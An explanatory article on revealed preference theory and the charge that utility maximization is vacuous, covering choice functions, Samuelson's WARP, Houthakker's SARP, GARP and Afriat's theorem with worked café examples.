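# Revealed preference theory and the charge that utility maximization is vacuous

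## What does it mean to maximize utility, and what is the charge?

Utility maximization is the assumption that a person chooses whichever available option ranks highest in their preferences. Economists apply it to shoppers, workers, firms and voters, and a few have applied it to rats. In revealed preference theory, which the American economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938, economists start instead with the choices they can observe and check whether any ranking would account for them.

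The empirical content of a theory is the set of possible observations that it rules out, and a theory that rules out none is vacuous. For most of a century, critics have charged that utility maximization is vacuous because, for anything a person might do, an economist can find some ranking of the options that puts that act first. A similar argument has since begun over whether theorems about coherent preference put any real limit on the behaviour of AI systems.

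### Options, menus and orderings

A café sells coffee, tea and juice. Each drink is an option, and the drinks on offer on one occasion form a menu. When the juice runs out, the menu is {coffee, tea}. A choice function is a rule that states what the customer takes from each menu. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, count an agent as a decision-maker only if she takes one option from every menu and takes the same one whenever the same menu returns. A customer who picks coffee from {coffee, tea} on Monday and tea from it on Tuesday has no choice function, unless the observer decides that something about the options changed overnight.

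A preference ordering is a person's ranking of all the options that is complete (she can compare any two) and transitive (if coffee is at least as good as tea, and tea as juice, then coffee is at least as good as juice). A utility function represents such a ranking by assigning a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. If she ranks coffee over tea over juice, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, as do 100, 7 and −4. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the first set doesn't mean that coffee is three times as good as juice.

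To rationalize a set of choices is to find an ordering, or a utility function, under which every observed choice was a best available one. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe utility maximization as the existence of a function *u* such that the things chosen from each menu are the things that maximize *u*. The maximization hypothesis is that every agent's choices can be rationalized by some preference ordering. It does not specify what the ordering is about. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that the definition would still apply if the agent were maximizing "glitch", a quantity nobody has ever heard of.

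The encyclopedia article *Utility* traces the word back to usefulness. Galiani in 1750 defined it as the capacity of a thing to bring us felicity, and Bentham defined it similarly. On that older view, utility is a quantity of benefit or pleasure, and people choose things because of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, economists of the 1930s such as Hicks and Allen wanted to remove this psychology of pleasure from economics. In the modern theory, the preference comes first and the theorist builds the utility function to reflect it. A woman who gives away her savings may be maximizing utility in this sense even if she feels miserable about it.

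For choices under risk, the theory uses expected utility. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a chooser ranks lotteries by expected utility if her preferences over them form an ordering and meet two further conditions. Continuity requires that when one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same extra lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. These utilities give more than an order, because they form an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, where the zero and the unit are arbitrary but comparisons between differences are not. Utility need not be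 proportional to money. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, discusses a person who takes $10 for certain over a 2 per cent chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. If her utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for $10 and 40 for $1,000, the gamble's expected utility is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so she maximizes expected utility by taking the $10.

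The hypothesis applies only to options whose outcomes (or lotteries over outcomes) the chooser can count on. In a game, the outcome also depends on what someone else does. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a two-player game in which a player picks strategy *a* when *a*, *b* and *c* are available, but *c* when only *a* and *c* are. No ordering of the three strategies could produce both choices. The player isn't being foolish, though, because removing *b* changes what his opponent will do and therefore what each strategy leads to.

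### Three charges under one name

The complaint applies to only some of the claims economists have made about self-interest. Hodgson separates the maximization of payoffs, meaning explicit rewards such as money, from the maximization of utility. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any positive offer and the first would make the smallest one. Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the game in many societies and rarely saw that outcome. The payoff version is therefore testable, and on Hodgson's reading of the evidence it is false. The same results do not refute utility maximization, because an economist can include fairness or honour in the players' utility. Critics object to how easily the theory can be repaired in this way,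 but they have drawn at least three different conclusions from it.

One version of the charge is that utility maximization is true by definition. If "she prefers coffee to tea" means only that she took coffee when she could have had tea, then "people choose what they prefer" is true in the same way as "triangles have three sides". Hodgson quotes Amartya Sen's 1977 complaint about explaining behaviour "in terms of preferences, which are in turn defined only by behaviour". Some economists have nonetheless embraced the link to choice. Murray Rothbard's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* builds on what he calls demonstrated preference, which he derives from actual choices, and answers the charge of tautology. Defining preference as choice makes each single preference true by definition, but it leaves open whether the preferences form a ranking. If a customer takes coffee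 over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, then by definition she prefers the first drink in each pair, yet no ordering contains all three preferences.

The fitting charge is that some utility function will fit whatever anyone does, so no evidence could count against the theory. Critics who make this charge grant that preference and choice are different things. Samuelson himself saw the problem in 1937, when he wrote that "all types of observable behaviour might conceivably result from such an assumption". Hodgson presses this charge and distinguishes it from the definitional one. He argues that the hypothesis is not a tautology, since people could conceivably maximize nothing, but that observation could never show it to be false. He complains that several authors, including Herbert Simon, have confused the two ideas. Dasgupta and colleagues agree that the hypothesis is not a tautology,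 since logic does not guarantee that an ordering will rationalize a given choice function. They also think that an outside observer cannot refute it, but because it is difficult to know which options the agent thought she was facing.

A critic who makes the borrowed-content charge can accept that economists make real predictions but deny that those predictions come from the maximization assumption. Hodgson quotes the methodologist Mark Blaug: "The rationality hypothesis by itself is rather weak." Blaug thought it needed auxiliary assumptions to yield anything interesting, and Hodgson applies the point to Gary Becker, the Chicago economist who used utility maximization to explain a good deal of social life outside the market. In the café example, "she maximizes utility" implies nothing by itself about tomorrow's order. If we add that she chose coffee over tea today and that her tastes will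 be the same tomorrow, we can predict that she will choose coffee over tea again.

It matters which of these charges a critic has in mind, because they call for different replies and are hard to reconcile. If utility maximization is true by definition, it cannot also be a claim that might be false without our ever finding out. Anyone who says that the predictions come from the added assumptions concedes that the theory and those assumptions together make predictions.

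### Counting what an ordering forbids

Part of the fitting charge can be checked by counting in small cases. With coffee, tea and juice, four menus offer a real choice, namely the three pairs and the full menu of three. The customer can choose either drink from each pair and any of the three from the full menu, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. There are only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 strict orderings (orderings without ties). Each ordering determines a choice from every menu, and no two produce the same choice function, so strict orderings rationalize 6 of the 24 patterns and rule out the other 18. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) also relies on this one-to-one match between strict orderings and the choice functions they produce.

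The forbidden patterns are of two kinds. Of the eight ways to choose from the three pairs, two form a cycle, and no choice from the full menu can make them fit a ranking, so they account for 2 × 3 = 6 forbidden patterns. The other six ways rank the drinks from best to worst, but the customer may still choose a drink other than her top-ranked one when all three are on offer. She can do that in two ways for each ranking, which gives the other 12.

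The forbidden share grows very quickly as options are added. With water on the list, there are six pairs, four triples and one menu of four, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions but only 24 strict orderings. *Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) gives the general formula for the number of choice functions, which is the product of the sizes of all menus with more than one option.

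| Options | Possible choice functions | Strict orderings | Share that an ordering rationalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 24 | 1 in 864 |
| 5 | 309,586,821,120 | 120 | about 1 in 2.6 billion |

Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements*, reach the 864 another way, by ignoring the names of the options and counting patterns. A is the drink the customer takes from the full menu of four, B is the one she takes from the three left once A is gone, C is the one she takes from the last two, and D is the leftover. Those three choices only assign the labels. Eight menus remain, three triples and five pairs, and she can choose from them in 3³ × 2⁵ = 864 ways. Exactly one of those fits an ordering, the one in which she takes A whenever it is available, B when A is not, and C when neither is.

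These figures are shares of the logically possible patterns and don't measure how many people behave like maximizers. They show how easily a non-maximizer could fail to look like a maximizer. A customer who rolled fair dice at every menu would look like one once in 864 tries. Economists have proposed looser theories for people who break the rules of maximization. In one of these, the theory of limited attention, the customer maximizes an ordering but overlooks some of the drinks. Giarlotta and colleagues find that this theory allows 324 of the 864 patterns. A theory of bias towards a default option allows 6. Maximization allows only 1, so it can't be faulted here for accommodating too much.

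### How the content disappears

All of this assumes that someone has watched the customer choose from every possible menu, which Giarlotta and colleagues admit hardly ever happens. If the observer sees only some menus, there may be no choices she could make that conflict with utility maximization. Suppose the observer sees her choose twice, once from {coffee, tea} and once from {juice, water}. She could make four different pairs of choices, and some ordering rationalizes each of them. The same is true for any number of menus, provided that each appears once and no option appears on two of them. An ordering that ranks everything she took above everything she left will always fit, because she never both took and left the same option.

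Dasgupta and colleagues note that the observer can find a violation only if some option appears on two menus. Even that is not always enough. If the observer sees choices only from {coffee, tea} and {tea, juice}, all four possible patterns fit an ordering. Adding {coffee, juice} gives eight patterns, and a maximizer cannot produce the two circular ones. Adding the full menu of three brings us back to 24 patterns, of which 6 fit an ordering. The empirical content therefore depends on both the hypothesis and the overlap between the menus. An economist who counts Monday's coffee and Tuesday's coffee as different options removes that overlap by definition.

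Allowing ties makes choices even easier to rationalize. The counts above used strict orderings, but a preference ordering can include indifference, so the customer could be indifferent among all the drinks. If every drink has a utility of 0, whatever she chooses from any menu is a best available option, because nothing else on the menu has a higher utility. This one ordering rationalizes all 24 patterns, all 20,736, and the choices of the woman who goes round in circles. A constant utility function therefore fits any choices at all.

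This supports the fitting charge only in a trivial way, since the constant function fits every choice by ranking all options equally. Still, the maximization hypothesis, read literally and with ties allowed, is vacuous for data in which we see one choice per menu. It can be tested on such data only if ties are restricted. Dasgupta and colleagues restrict them in their definition of a maximizer, by requiring the chosen option to be the only best one on its menu. Another approach is to ask the customer for every drink she would be content with. If she is indifferent among all the drinks, she should name the whole menu every time, and we can check whether she does. For shoppers on a budget, economists usually assume that more is better, which rules out indifference between a full basket and the same basket without the bread. GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, tests maximization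 together with an assumption of that kind. One can treat such a restriction as part of the hypothesis or as an addition to it, and a critic who treats it as an addition already has a small case of borrowed content.

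## Why did economists start defining preference by choice?

Economists turned to choice because they had lost confidence that anyone could measure utility. The economists who built demand theory in the 1870s used the older idea of utility as pleasure and relied on introspection to learn about it. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, recounts the standard history, parts of which he disputes. In that history, scientists had stopped accepting introspection as a form of observation by the early twentieth century, so economists looked for foundations that didn't depend on it.

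The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had already shown that economists could give up part of the older idea of utility. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, Hicks and Allen (1934) credit him with proving that a person's behaviour is enough to construct a scale of preferences, but not to single out one utility function.

Hicks and Allen then had to rebuild demand theory, because marginal utility (the extra utility from one more unit) has no definite size if utility has none. They replaced it with the marginal rate of substitution, for example the amount of tea that would just make up for losing a small unit of coffee. On a diagram with coffee on one axis and tea on the other, this rate is the slope of an indifference curve, which joins the baskets that a person ranks equally. They also assumed that the more coffee she has already traded for tea, the more tea she will want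 for the next unit of coffee. Hicks admitted that making this universal was "a serious assumption", but thought it justifiable until someone produced significant facts against it.

### A postulate about purchases

In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson turned the ordinalists' criticism against their own theory. He saw no reason to think that people could know the slopes of indifference curves by introspection if they couldn't know utility that way. He considered it circular to defend the assumption about slopes on the grounds that it leads to plausible demand. He also wrote that the discrediting of utility as a psychological concept had exposed its "emptiness". So the worry about vacuity was one of the reasons for inventing revealed preference theory.

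Samuelson proposed to start from purchases. Suppose a shopper buys basket *x* when she could have afforded a different basket *y*. In his later terminology, *x* is then directly revealed preferred to *y*. His postulate, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), is that *y* is never also directly revealed preferred to *x*. It is stated only in terms of prices, incomes and purchases.

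One implication of WARP is that the shopper buys the same basket if all prices and her income double. She can still afford exactly the same baskets, so buying a different one would reveal each basket preferred to the other, which WARP rules out.

WARP also yields a version of the law of demand. Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and a customer with $12 buys four of each. Coffee then goes up to $3, and someone gives her an extra $4 so that she can still just afford four of each. She can now also afford five coffees and one tea, which cost $16. But buying them would violate WARP, because that basket cost only $11 at the old prices, when she chose four of each instead. She could buy three coffees and seven teas without violating WARP, because that basket cost $13 at the old prices and she had only $12.

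In general, let *p* and *x* be the old prices and basket, and *p′* and *x′* the new ones, with the new income just enough to buy *x*. If she spends all of that income on a different basket, then *p′·x′* = *p′·x*, where the dot means multiplying each price by its quantity and adding the results. WARP requires that *p·x′* > *p·x*, since otherwise she could have afforded *x′* before. Subtracting this inequality from the equation gives (*p′* − *p*)·(*x′* − *x*) < 0. If only one price has risen, she must buy less of that good.

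Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, credit Samuelson with deriving almost all the restrictions on demand that Hicks had obtained from utility maximization. But Samuelson could not show that, with three or more goods, a shopper who obeys WARP must be choosing according to a consistent set of indifference curves.

### Preference comes back

Ten years later Samuelson was using purchases to draw indifference curves, which he had wanted to do without. Ian Little, an Oxford economist, had proved that enough well-chosen observations of prices and quantities for two goods trace out the equivalent of an indifference curve. Samuelson gave a more direct proof in *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948).

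The method uses prices as slopes. It starts from a basket A that the shopper buys and moves a short way along her budget line, the line of baskets that cost the same as A. She could have afforded any basket on that line, so A is revealed preferred to the new basket. The next step is to find the prices at which she would buy the new basket and move a short way along that budget line. Repeating this gives a broken line of baskets, all revealed worse than A, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. As the steps get shorter, the broken line approaches the indifference curve through A from below.

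Samuelson wrote that a consumer "reveals his preference pattern-if there is such a consistent pattern". This brings back preference as something that purchases are evidence of. It also allows that a consumer's preferences may not form a consistent pattern, and this possibility gives the theory its empirical content.

In 1952 the Cambridge economist Dennis Robertson still described revealed preference as an account of the consumer's purchases "without making any assumption about what goes on in his mind". Bossert and Suzumura find this reading of the 1938 programme understandable, but they cite the 1948 sentence as evidence that Samuelson was in fact concerned with the consumer's mind.

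### Slopes that do not join up

The method works for two goods because small slopes in a plane can be joined into curves. With three goods, the baskets a shopper considers as good as her current one form a small tilted tile instead of a short line, and the tiles at neighbouring baskets may not fit together into a surface. If they don't, she could make a series of small swaps, coffee for tea, tea for juice and juice for coffee, each at a rate that leaves her indifferent, and end up with the same amounts of tea and juice but less coffee. No utility function could describe her preferences, because her utility would have to stay constant at every swap and yet be lower at the end.

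The integrability problem is to find the conditions under which a consumer's local trade-offs between goods fit together into complete indifference surfaces. The American economist Irving Fisher had pointed out the difficulty before Pareto, and Hicks and Allen dismissed it in a footnote as being of "doubtful economic significance". It mattered a great deal to Samuelson, because a choice-based theory that left it unsolved would be weaker than the utility theory he meant to replace.

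One of the conditions involves small price changes. Suppose the price of coffee rises slightly, the customer receives just enough money to afford her old basket, and we record how her purchases of tea respond. We then do the same with the price of tea and her purchases of coffee. If she maximizes utility, the two responses per dollar of price change must be equal. Economists call the table of all such responses the Slutsky matrix, and this equality makes it symmetric. Utility maximization also requires the matrix to be negative semi-definite, which extends the coffee-price result to any combination of small price changes. WARP implies negative semi-definiteness but not symmetry. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that WARP had taken him "almost all the way" to utility theory.

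The Dutch economist Hendrik Houthakker supplied the missing part that same year by extending WARP, which compares two baskets at a time, to chains of any length. If A is revealed preferred to B, B to C, and so on to Z, then Z must never be revealed preferred to A. Samuelson restated this as SARP, the strong axiom of revealed preference. The two formulations differ slightly in general, but Bossert and Suzumura note that they agree when the shopper buys exactly one basket from each budget.

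A maximizer with a single best basket in every budget obeys SARP. If A has more utility than B, and B more than C, then C can't have more than A. Houthakker proved the harder converse, that if a shopper's demand satisfies SARP, some ordinal utility function accounts for that demand. He concluded that the revealed preference and utility approaches were "formally the same".

Bossert and Suzumura observe that this outcome could be considered "a pathetic collapse" when measured against the aim Samuelson declared in 1938. For anyone worried about vacuity, it was much better. In 1937 Samuelson had feared that any observable behaviour might be compatible with utility maximization. Houthakker's theorem identifies the behaviour that is incompatible with it, at least for a shopper who spends her whole budget and buys one definite basket at each set of prices and income. Her purchases must never reveal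 a cycle of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The charge that a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour therefore fails for her, although a critic can still ask how much this result depends on the extra conditions.

### Two goods, three goods and any menu

It was not yet clear that the longer chains were needed. In 1958 Hugh Rose proved that they are not needed when there are only two goods, because any demand that satisfies WARP then also satisfies SARP. *Transitivity of preferences* relates this to the Slutsky matrix, which is automatically symmetric for two goods. If the customer's compensated purchases of coffee fall, all the money she saves has to go to tea, so the two cross-price effects cannot differ.

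Three goods leave room for a circle. Suppose a café customer has $2 a day and faces these prices:

| Day | Coffee | Tea | Juice | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | one coffee |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | one tea |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | one juice |

A shopper buys coffee on Monday when she could have bought tea, tea on Tuesday when she could have bought juice, and juice on Wednesday when she could have bought coffee. Her purchases reveal that she prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice, and juice to coffee. This cycle violates the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP). No two days contradict each other, so she still satisfies the weak axiom (WARP). She couldn't afford coffee when she bought tea, tea when she bought juice, or juice when she bought coffee.

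Three purchases don't settle the question, however, because Samuelson's theory was about a complete demand function, which gives her purchase at every combination of prices and income, and extending this table to all budgets might break WARP somewhere. In 1960 the mathematician David Gale settled it by constructing a complete demand function for three goods that satisfies WARP everywhere but violates SARP.

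Kenneth Arrow had found a way round the difficulty in 1959. He argued that the intuition behind WARP does not depend on the shape of a budget, so it should apply to any finite menu. Suppose the customer takes coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee when the café offers them in pairs, and then chooses from all three. If she takes coffee, she rejects juice, which she took over coffee before. If she takes tea or juice, she contradicts one of her other choices in the same way. WARP therefore excludes the circle without SARP. Arrow had assumed that the observer needs every finite menu for this, but Amartya Sen later showed that the menus of two and three options are enough.

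The simplification requires people to choose from every pair and triple of baskets, which shops do not normally make them do. Sen replied that this is no objection if economists treat WARP as an axiom about rational choice, because they then have no reason to restrict it to budgets. The objection is stronger if WARP is a hypothesis about what people do. According to lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac, Sen also observed that economists did not usually test the axioms.

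In the 1960s Marcel Richter and others dropped the requirement that the observer see choices from particular kinds of menu. On an arbitrary collection of menus, WARP is again too weak, as the example of the three pairs without the triple shows. Kotaro Suzumura later proved that an ordering rationalizes the choices exactly when they satisfy a version of Houthakker's axiom that allows ties. This version requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from *x* to *y*, the chooser never takes *y* and rejects *x* when both are available. Economists could now ask which choices maximization rules out in any setting, even one without prices or quantities.

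### Did Samuelson have one aim or three?

By the 1960s most economists regarded revealed preference theory as finished. In 1961 Houthakker described its purpose as finding equivalent axioms for preferences and for demand. Stanley Wong's *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (1978) objected that this had not always been the theory's purpose. Critical Rationalism's *Congratulations to Stanley Wong and his helpers* (2013) traces his approach to the philosopher Karl Popper, through Joseph Agassi and Lawrence Boland, who taught Wong.

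Wong finds "at least three different and mutually inconsistent interpretations" of the problem in Samuelson's own papers. According to Vienneau's (2009) summary, the 1938 paper was meant to replace utility theory with a theory that used nothing unobservable. In 1948 the aim was to construct a person's indifference map from her purchases. By 1950, on Wong's account, Samuelson was looking for the observational equivalent of ordinal utility theory. These aims do conflict. An economist who sets out to recover an indifference map assumes that the shopper has one, an assumption the 1938 theory was supposed to avoid. And if the finished theory is equivalent to utility theory, it is hard to present it as a replacement.

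Hands (2014) offers a more forgiving interpretation in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*. He regards revealed preference as a broad programme of several theories that share some features but differ sharply in others. He also uses Samuelson's archives to examine whether Samuelson changed his mind about the programme's foundations, a question he calls "Das Paul Samuelson Problem". According to Isaac's notes, one shift came as early as 1947, when Samuelson allowed that the choice and preference approaches could be complementary.

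If Hands is right, Wong has found disagreements between theories rather than a contradiction within one. Wong still has a good argument against anyone who cites Houthakker's theorem as proof that economics has eliminated utility. Whatever Samuelson wanted to use it for, the theorem shows only that the strong axiom of revealed preference and utility maximization permit the same purchases, which doesn't rule out a preference behind them.

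### From a demand function to a list of purchases

A more practical obstacle to testing any of this was that nobody has ever observed a complete demand function, which covers every possible combination of prices and income. Samuelson wrote in 1953 that the narrow version of the theory is limited to "a finite set" of price and quantity data. Houthakker's theorem did not give the conditions such a set must meet for a utility function to fit it.

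In 1967, Sydney Afriat found a condition on a finite list of purchases and their prices that holds exactly when some utility function, other than a trivial one such as a constant function, rationalizes the list. Isaac describes the result as an equivalence between the absence of certain cycles and the existence of a solution to a linear programming problem, a standard type of calculation with linear inequalities. An economist could therefore check a household's actual shopping records against the condition.

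The usual statistical methods could not do this. Economists commonly chose a formula for demand and estimated its coefficients from data. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, for example, the shopper spends a fixed share of her income on each good. As Isaac points out, if the economist requires those shares to be positive and add up to one, the estimated demand is always consistent with utility maximization, whatever the shopper did. The charge that utility maximization can be fitted to any behavior is fair against this procedure, because the economist has built the conclusion into the formula.

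Isaac calls Afriat's paper "hard" and recommends Erwin Diewert's 1973 version as more accessible. He thinks Hal Varian's 1982 paper probably did the most to popularize the test. Varian called the method nonparametric because it needs only prices and the quantities bought, not a formula for demand or utility. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, lists Afriat, Diewert and Varian, along with Samuelson and Houthakker, among those who clarified the precise behavioural meaning of rational choice.

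## What do the revealed preference axioms forbid?

Afriat's condition applies to a list of purchases, such as a month of receipts from the café. Receipt *t* gives the prices *p*ₜ and the basket *x*ₜ the customer bought. A basket *y* would have cost *p*ₜ·*y* at those prices. Receipts don't record how much money she had, so economists treat what she spent as her whole budget. In *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2015) call this assumption "somewhat unavoidable".

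Basket *x*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to *y* if *p*ₜ·*y* ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ. If *y* would have cost strictly less, the revealed preference is strict. Basket *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to *y*, with no "directly", if a chain of these comparisons leads from one to the other through baskets she bought on other days. The axioms apply to every pair of receipts *t* and *s*:

| Axiom | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
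| WARP | *x*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to a different basket *x*ₛ | *p*ₛ·*x*ₜ > *p*ₛ·*x*ₛ |
| SARP | *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to a different basket *x*ₛ | *p*ₛ·*x*ₜ > *p*ₛ·*x*ₛ |
| GARP | *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to *x*ₛ | *p*ₛ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ·*x*ₛ |

The first two rows are Samuelson's and Houthakker's axioms, stated for a list of receipts. GARP applies to chains, as SARP does, but it allows *x*ₜ to cost exactly as much as *x*ₛ on the day she bought *x*ₛ, though not less.

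### Two receipts that conflict

Suppose coffee costs $1 and tea $2, and the customer buys one coffee and two teas. The next day coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and she buys two coffees and one tea. She spends $5 each time, and each time the other basket would have cost $4. Each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so her choices violate all three axioms.

On the first day she could have bought the second day's basket plus a third coffee. If she always likes more coffee, she must rank the first basket above the second. On the second day she could have bought the first day's basket plus a third tea, so if she always likes more tea, she must also rank the second basket above the first.

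A constant utility function still fits. Any function that fits must make her satiated at the second basket, two coffees and one tea. That basket must be at least as good as the first, which must be at least as good as everything she could afford on the first day. She could have bought the second basket that day with a dollar to spare, so she could also have afforded any basket slightly different from it. No small change to the second basket could therefore make her better off. Economists exclude this by assuming local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any basket there is another that she prefers. This is weaker than assuming that more is always better, since it allows her to dislike some goods.

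### A circle of three

The next set of receipts passes every comparison between two days:

| Day | Coffee | Tea | Juice | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $0.90 | $2 | one coffee |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | $0.90 | one tea |
| Wednesday | $0.90 | $2 | $1 | one juice |

As in the earlier circle of coffee, tea and juice, no two days conflict, so WARP holds. But the chain runs from coffee through tea to juice, so coffee should not have been cheaper than juice on Wednesday. It was ten cents cheaper, so the receipts violate both SARP and GARP.

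If we replace each $0.90 with $1, SARP still fails, because the chain still runs in a circle through three different baskets, but GARP now holds. When coffee and tea cost the same, her choice of coffee reveals only that coffee is at least as good, and she may be indifferent among all three drinks. A utility function that counts the drinks in a basket rationalizes all three purchases, since a dollar never buys more than one drink. SARP rules out these purchases because it requires a single best basket in every budget. Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that indifference curves can have flat parts under GARP but not under SARP.

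If the café sells fractions of a drink, indifference cannot explain her purchases at the original prices, because on Monday her dollar would have bought one and one-ninth teas. If it sells only whole drinks and she has no other use for ten cents, a utility function that counts drinks rationalizes those purchases too, even though they violate GARP. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a similar example with two goods and report a result by Polisson and Quah that a maximizer will satisfy GARP if she can spend her change on some divisible good, even one the economist never observes. So for goods sold in whole units, the test depends on small change being worth something to her. The conflict between the first two receipts doesn't depend on this, since the spare dollar bought a whole drink.

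### Checking a long list

Anyone can spot a circle in three receipts, but the number of possible circles grows exponentially with the length of the list. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, avoided checking them one by one. Crawford and De Rock describe his method in three steps:

1. For every pair of receipts, record whether the first basket is directly revealed preferred to the second.
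2. Add the indirect comparisons. If *x*₁ leads to *x*₂ and *x*₂ leads to *x*₃, record that *x*₁ leads to *x*₃, and continue until there is nothing to add. The result is called the transitive closure.
3. For every recorded comparison of *x*ₜ with *x*ₛ, check whether *x*ₜ cost strictly less than *x*ₛ on the day she bought *x*ₛ. If it ever did, the list violates GARP.

For the three café receipts, step 2 adds the comparison of coffee with juice, and step 3 shows that coffee was ten cents cheaper on Wednesday. Step 2 is the slowest. With Warshall's algorithm, the number of operations it takes is proportional to the cube of the number of receipts, or about a million for a hundred receipts.

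### Afriat's theorem

A list that violates GARP cannot come from a non-satiated maximizer, at least when goods are divisible. Afriat's theorem adds that every finite list that satisfies GARP could have come from one. It says that these four statements are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every receipt, such that *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of receipts.
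4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

A continuous utility function has no sudden jumps. A concave function gives a mixture of two baskets at least the average of their utilities, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. A strictly increasing function gives more utility to a basket that has more of some good and no less of any other.

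The inequalities in the third statement are called the Afriat inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, interpret *u*ₜ as the utility of basket *x*ₜ and λₜ as the extra utility that one more dollar would have brought her that day. A basket that would have cost $3 more that day can have at most 3λₜ more utility than the one she bought, and a basket that would have cost $3 less must have at least 3λₜ less.

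The inequalities rule out some purchases only because λₜ must be positive. If it could be zero, we could set every *u*ₜ and λₜ to zero and satisfy the inequalities for any list of purchases, which is the constant utility function again. With positive λₜ, the inequalities for the two conflicting receipts have no solution. The other basket was $1 cheaper each time, so the inequalities require *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible when both are positive.

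Utility maximization and non-satiation rule out purchases only when they are assumed together. Non-satiation alone forbids nothing, because someone who always wants more but ignores her preferences when she shops could buy anything. A critic therefore can't attribute the restrictions to non-satiation alone.

### How the proof works

The fourth statement implies the first because a strictly increasing utility function is locally non-satiated. To show that the first implies the second, suppose the customer maximizes a locally non-satiated utility function. Any basket she could have afforded has no more utility than the one she bought. A basket that would have cost strictly less has strictly less utility, because she could also have afforded a slightly better basket near it. A circle that violates GARP would then require a basket to have more utility than itself.

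Deriving the Afriat inequalities from GARP is harder. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) begins with lists that have no ties, where no other basket would have cost exactly what she spent that day. GARP then guarantees that on at least one day every other basket would have cost more than the one she bought. If there were no such day, we could start with any basket, move to one that was cheaper on the day she bought the first, and repeat this step from each new basket. Since the list is finite, we would eventually return to an earlier basket and complete a circle that GARP forbids.

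They set this receipt aside and find numbers for the remaining ones by the same method. Then they give its basket a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities at the other days' prices, and make its λ large enough to satisfy the inequalities at its own prices. This last step is always possible because every other basket cost more that day.

The argument fails when there are ties, meaning two baskets that cost the same, because raising λ then makes no difference. Fostel and colleagues say that Afriat's original proof was correct for lists without ties, and that Diewert and Varian gave correct but complicated proofs for the general case. Fostel and colleagues add two proofs of their own. One handles ties while still adding one receipt at a time, and the other uses linear programming.

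The last step constructs a utility function from the numbers. Suppose coffee costs $1 and tea $2 on Monday, and the customer spends $6 on four coffees and one tea. On Tuesday coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and she spends $4 on one coffee and two teas. Tuesday's basket would have cost $5 on Monday, and Monday's would have cost $9 on Tuesday. The Afriat inequalities are *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + 5λ₂, and one solution is *u*₁ = 1, *u*₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

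Each receipt now gives a formula for the utility of any basket with *c* coffees and *t* teas, namely the utility of the basket she bought plus λ times the extra cost at that day's prices. Monday's formula is 1 + (*c* + 2*t* − 6), and Tuesday's is 0 + (2*c* + *t* − 4). The utility function takes whichever is smaller:

*U*(*c*, *t*) = min{*c* + 2*t* − 5, 2*c* + *t* − 4}

Monday's basket has a utility of 1 and Tuesday's has 0. With $6 on Monday, she could afford only baskets with *c* + 2*t* ≤ 6, so none had a utility above 1. No basket she could afford with $4 on Tuesday had a utility above 0. She therefore bought a best available basket both times. The same construction works for any finite list, and the resulting utility function is continuous, concave and strictly increasing because it is the minimum of finitely many increasing linear functions.

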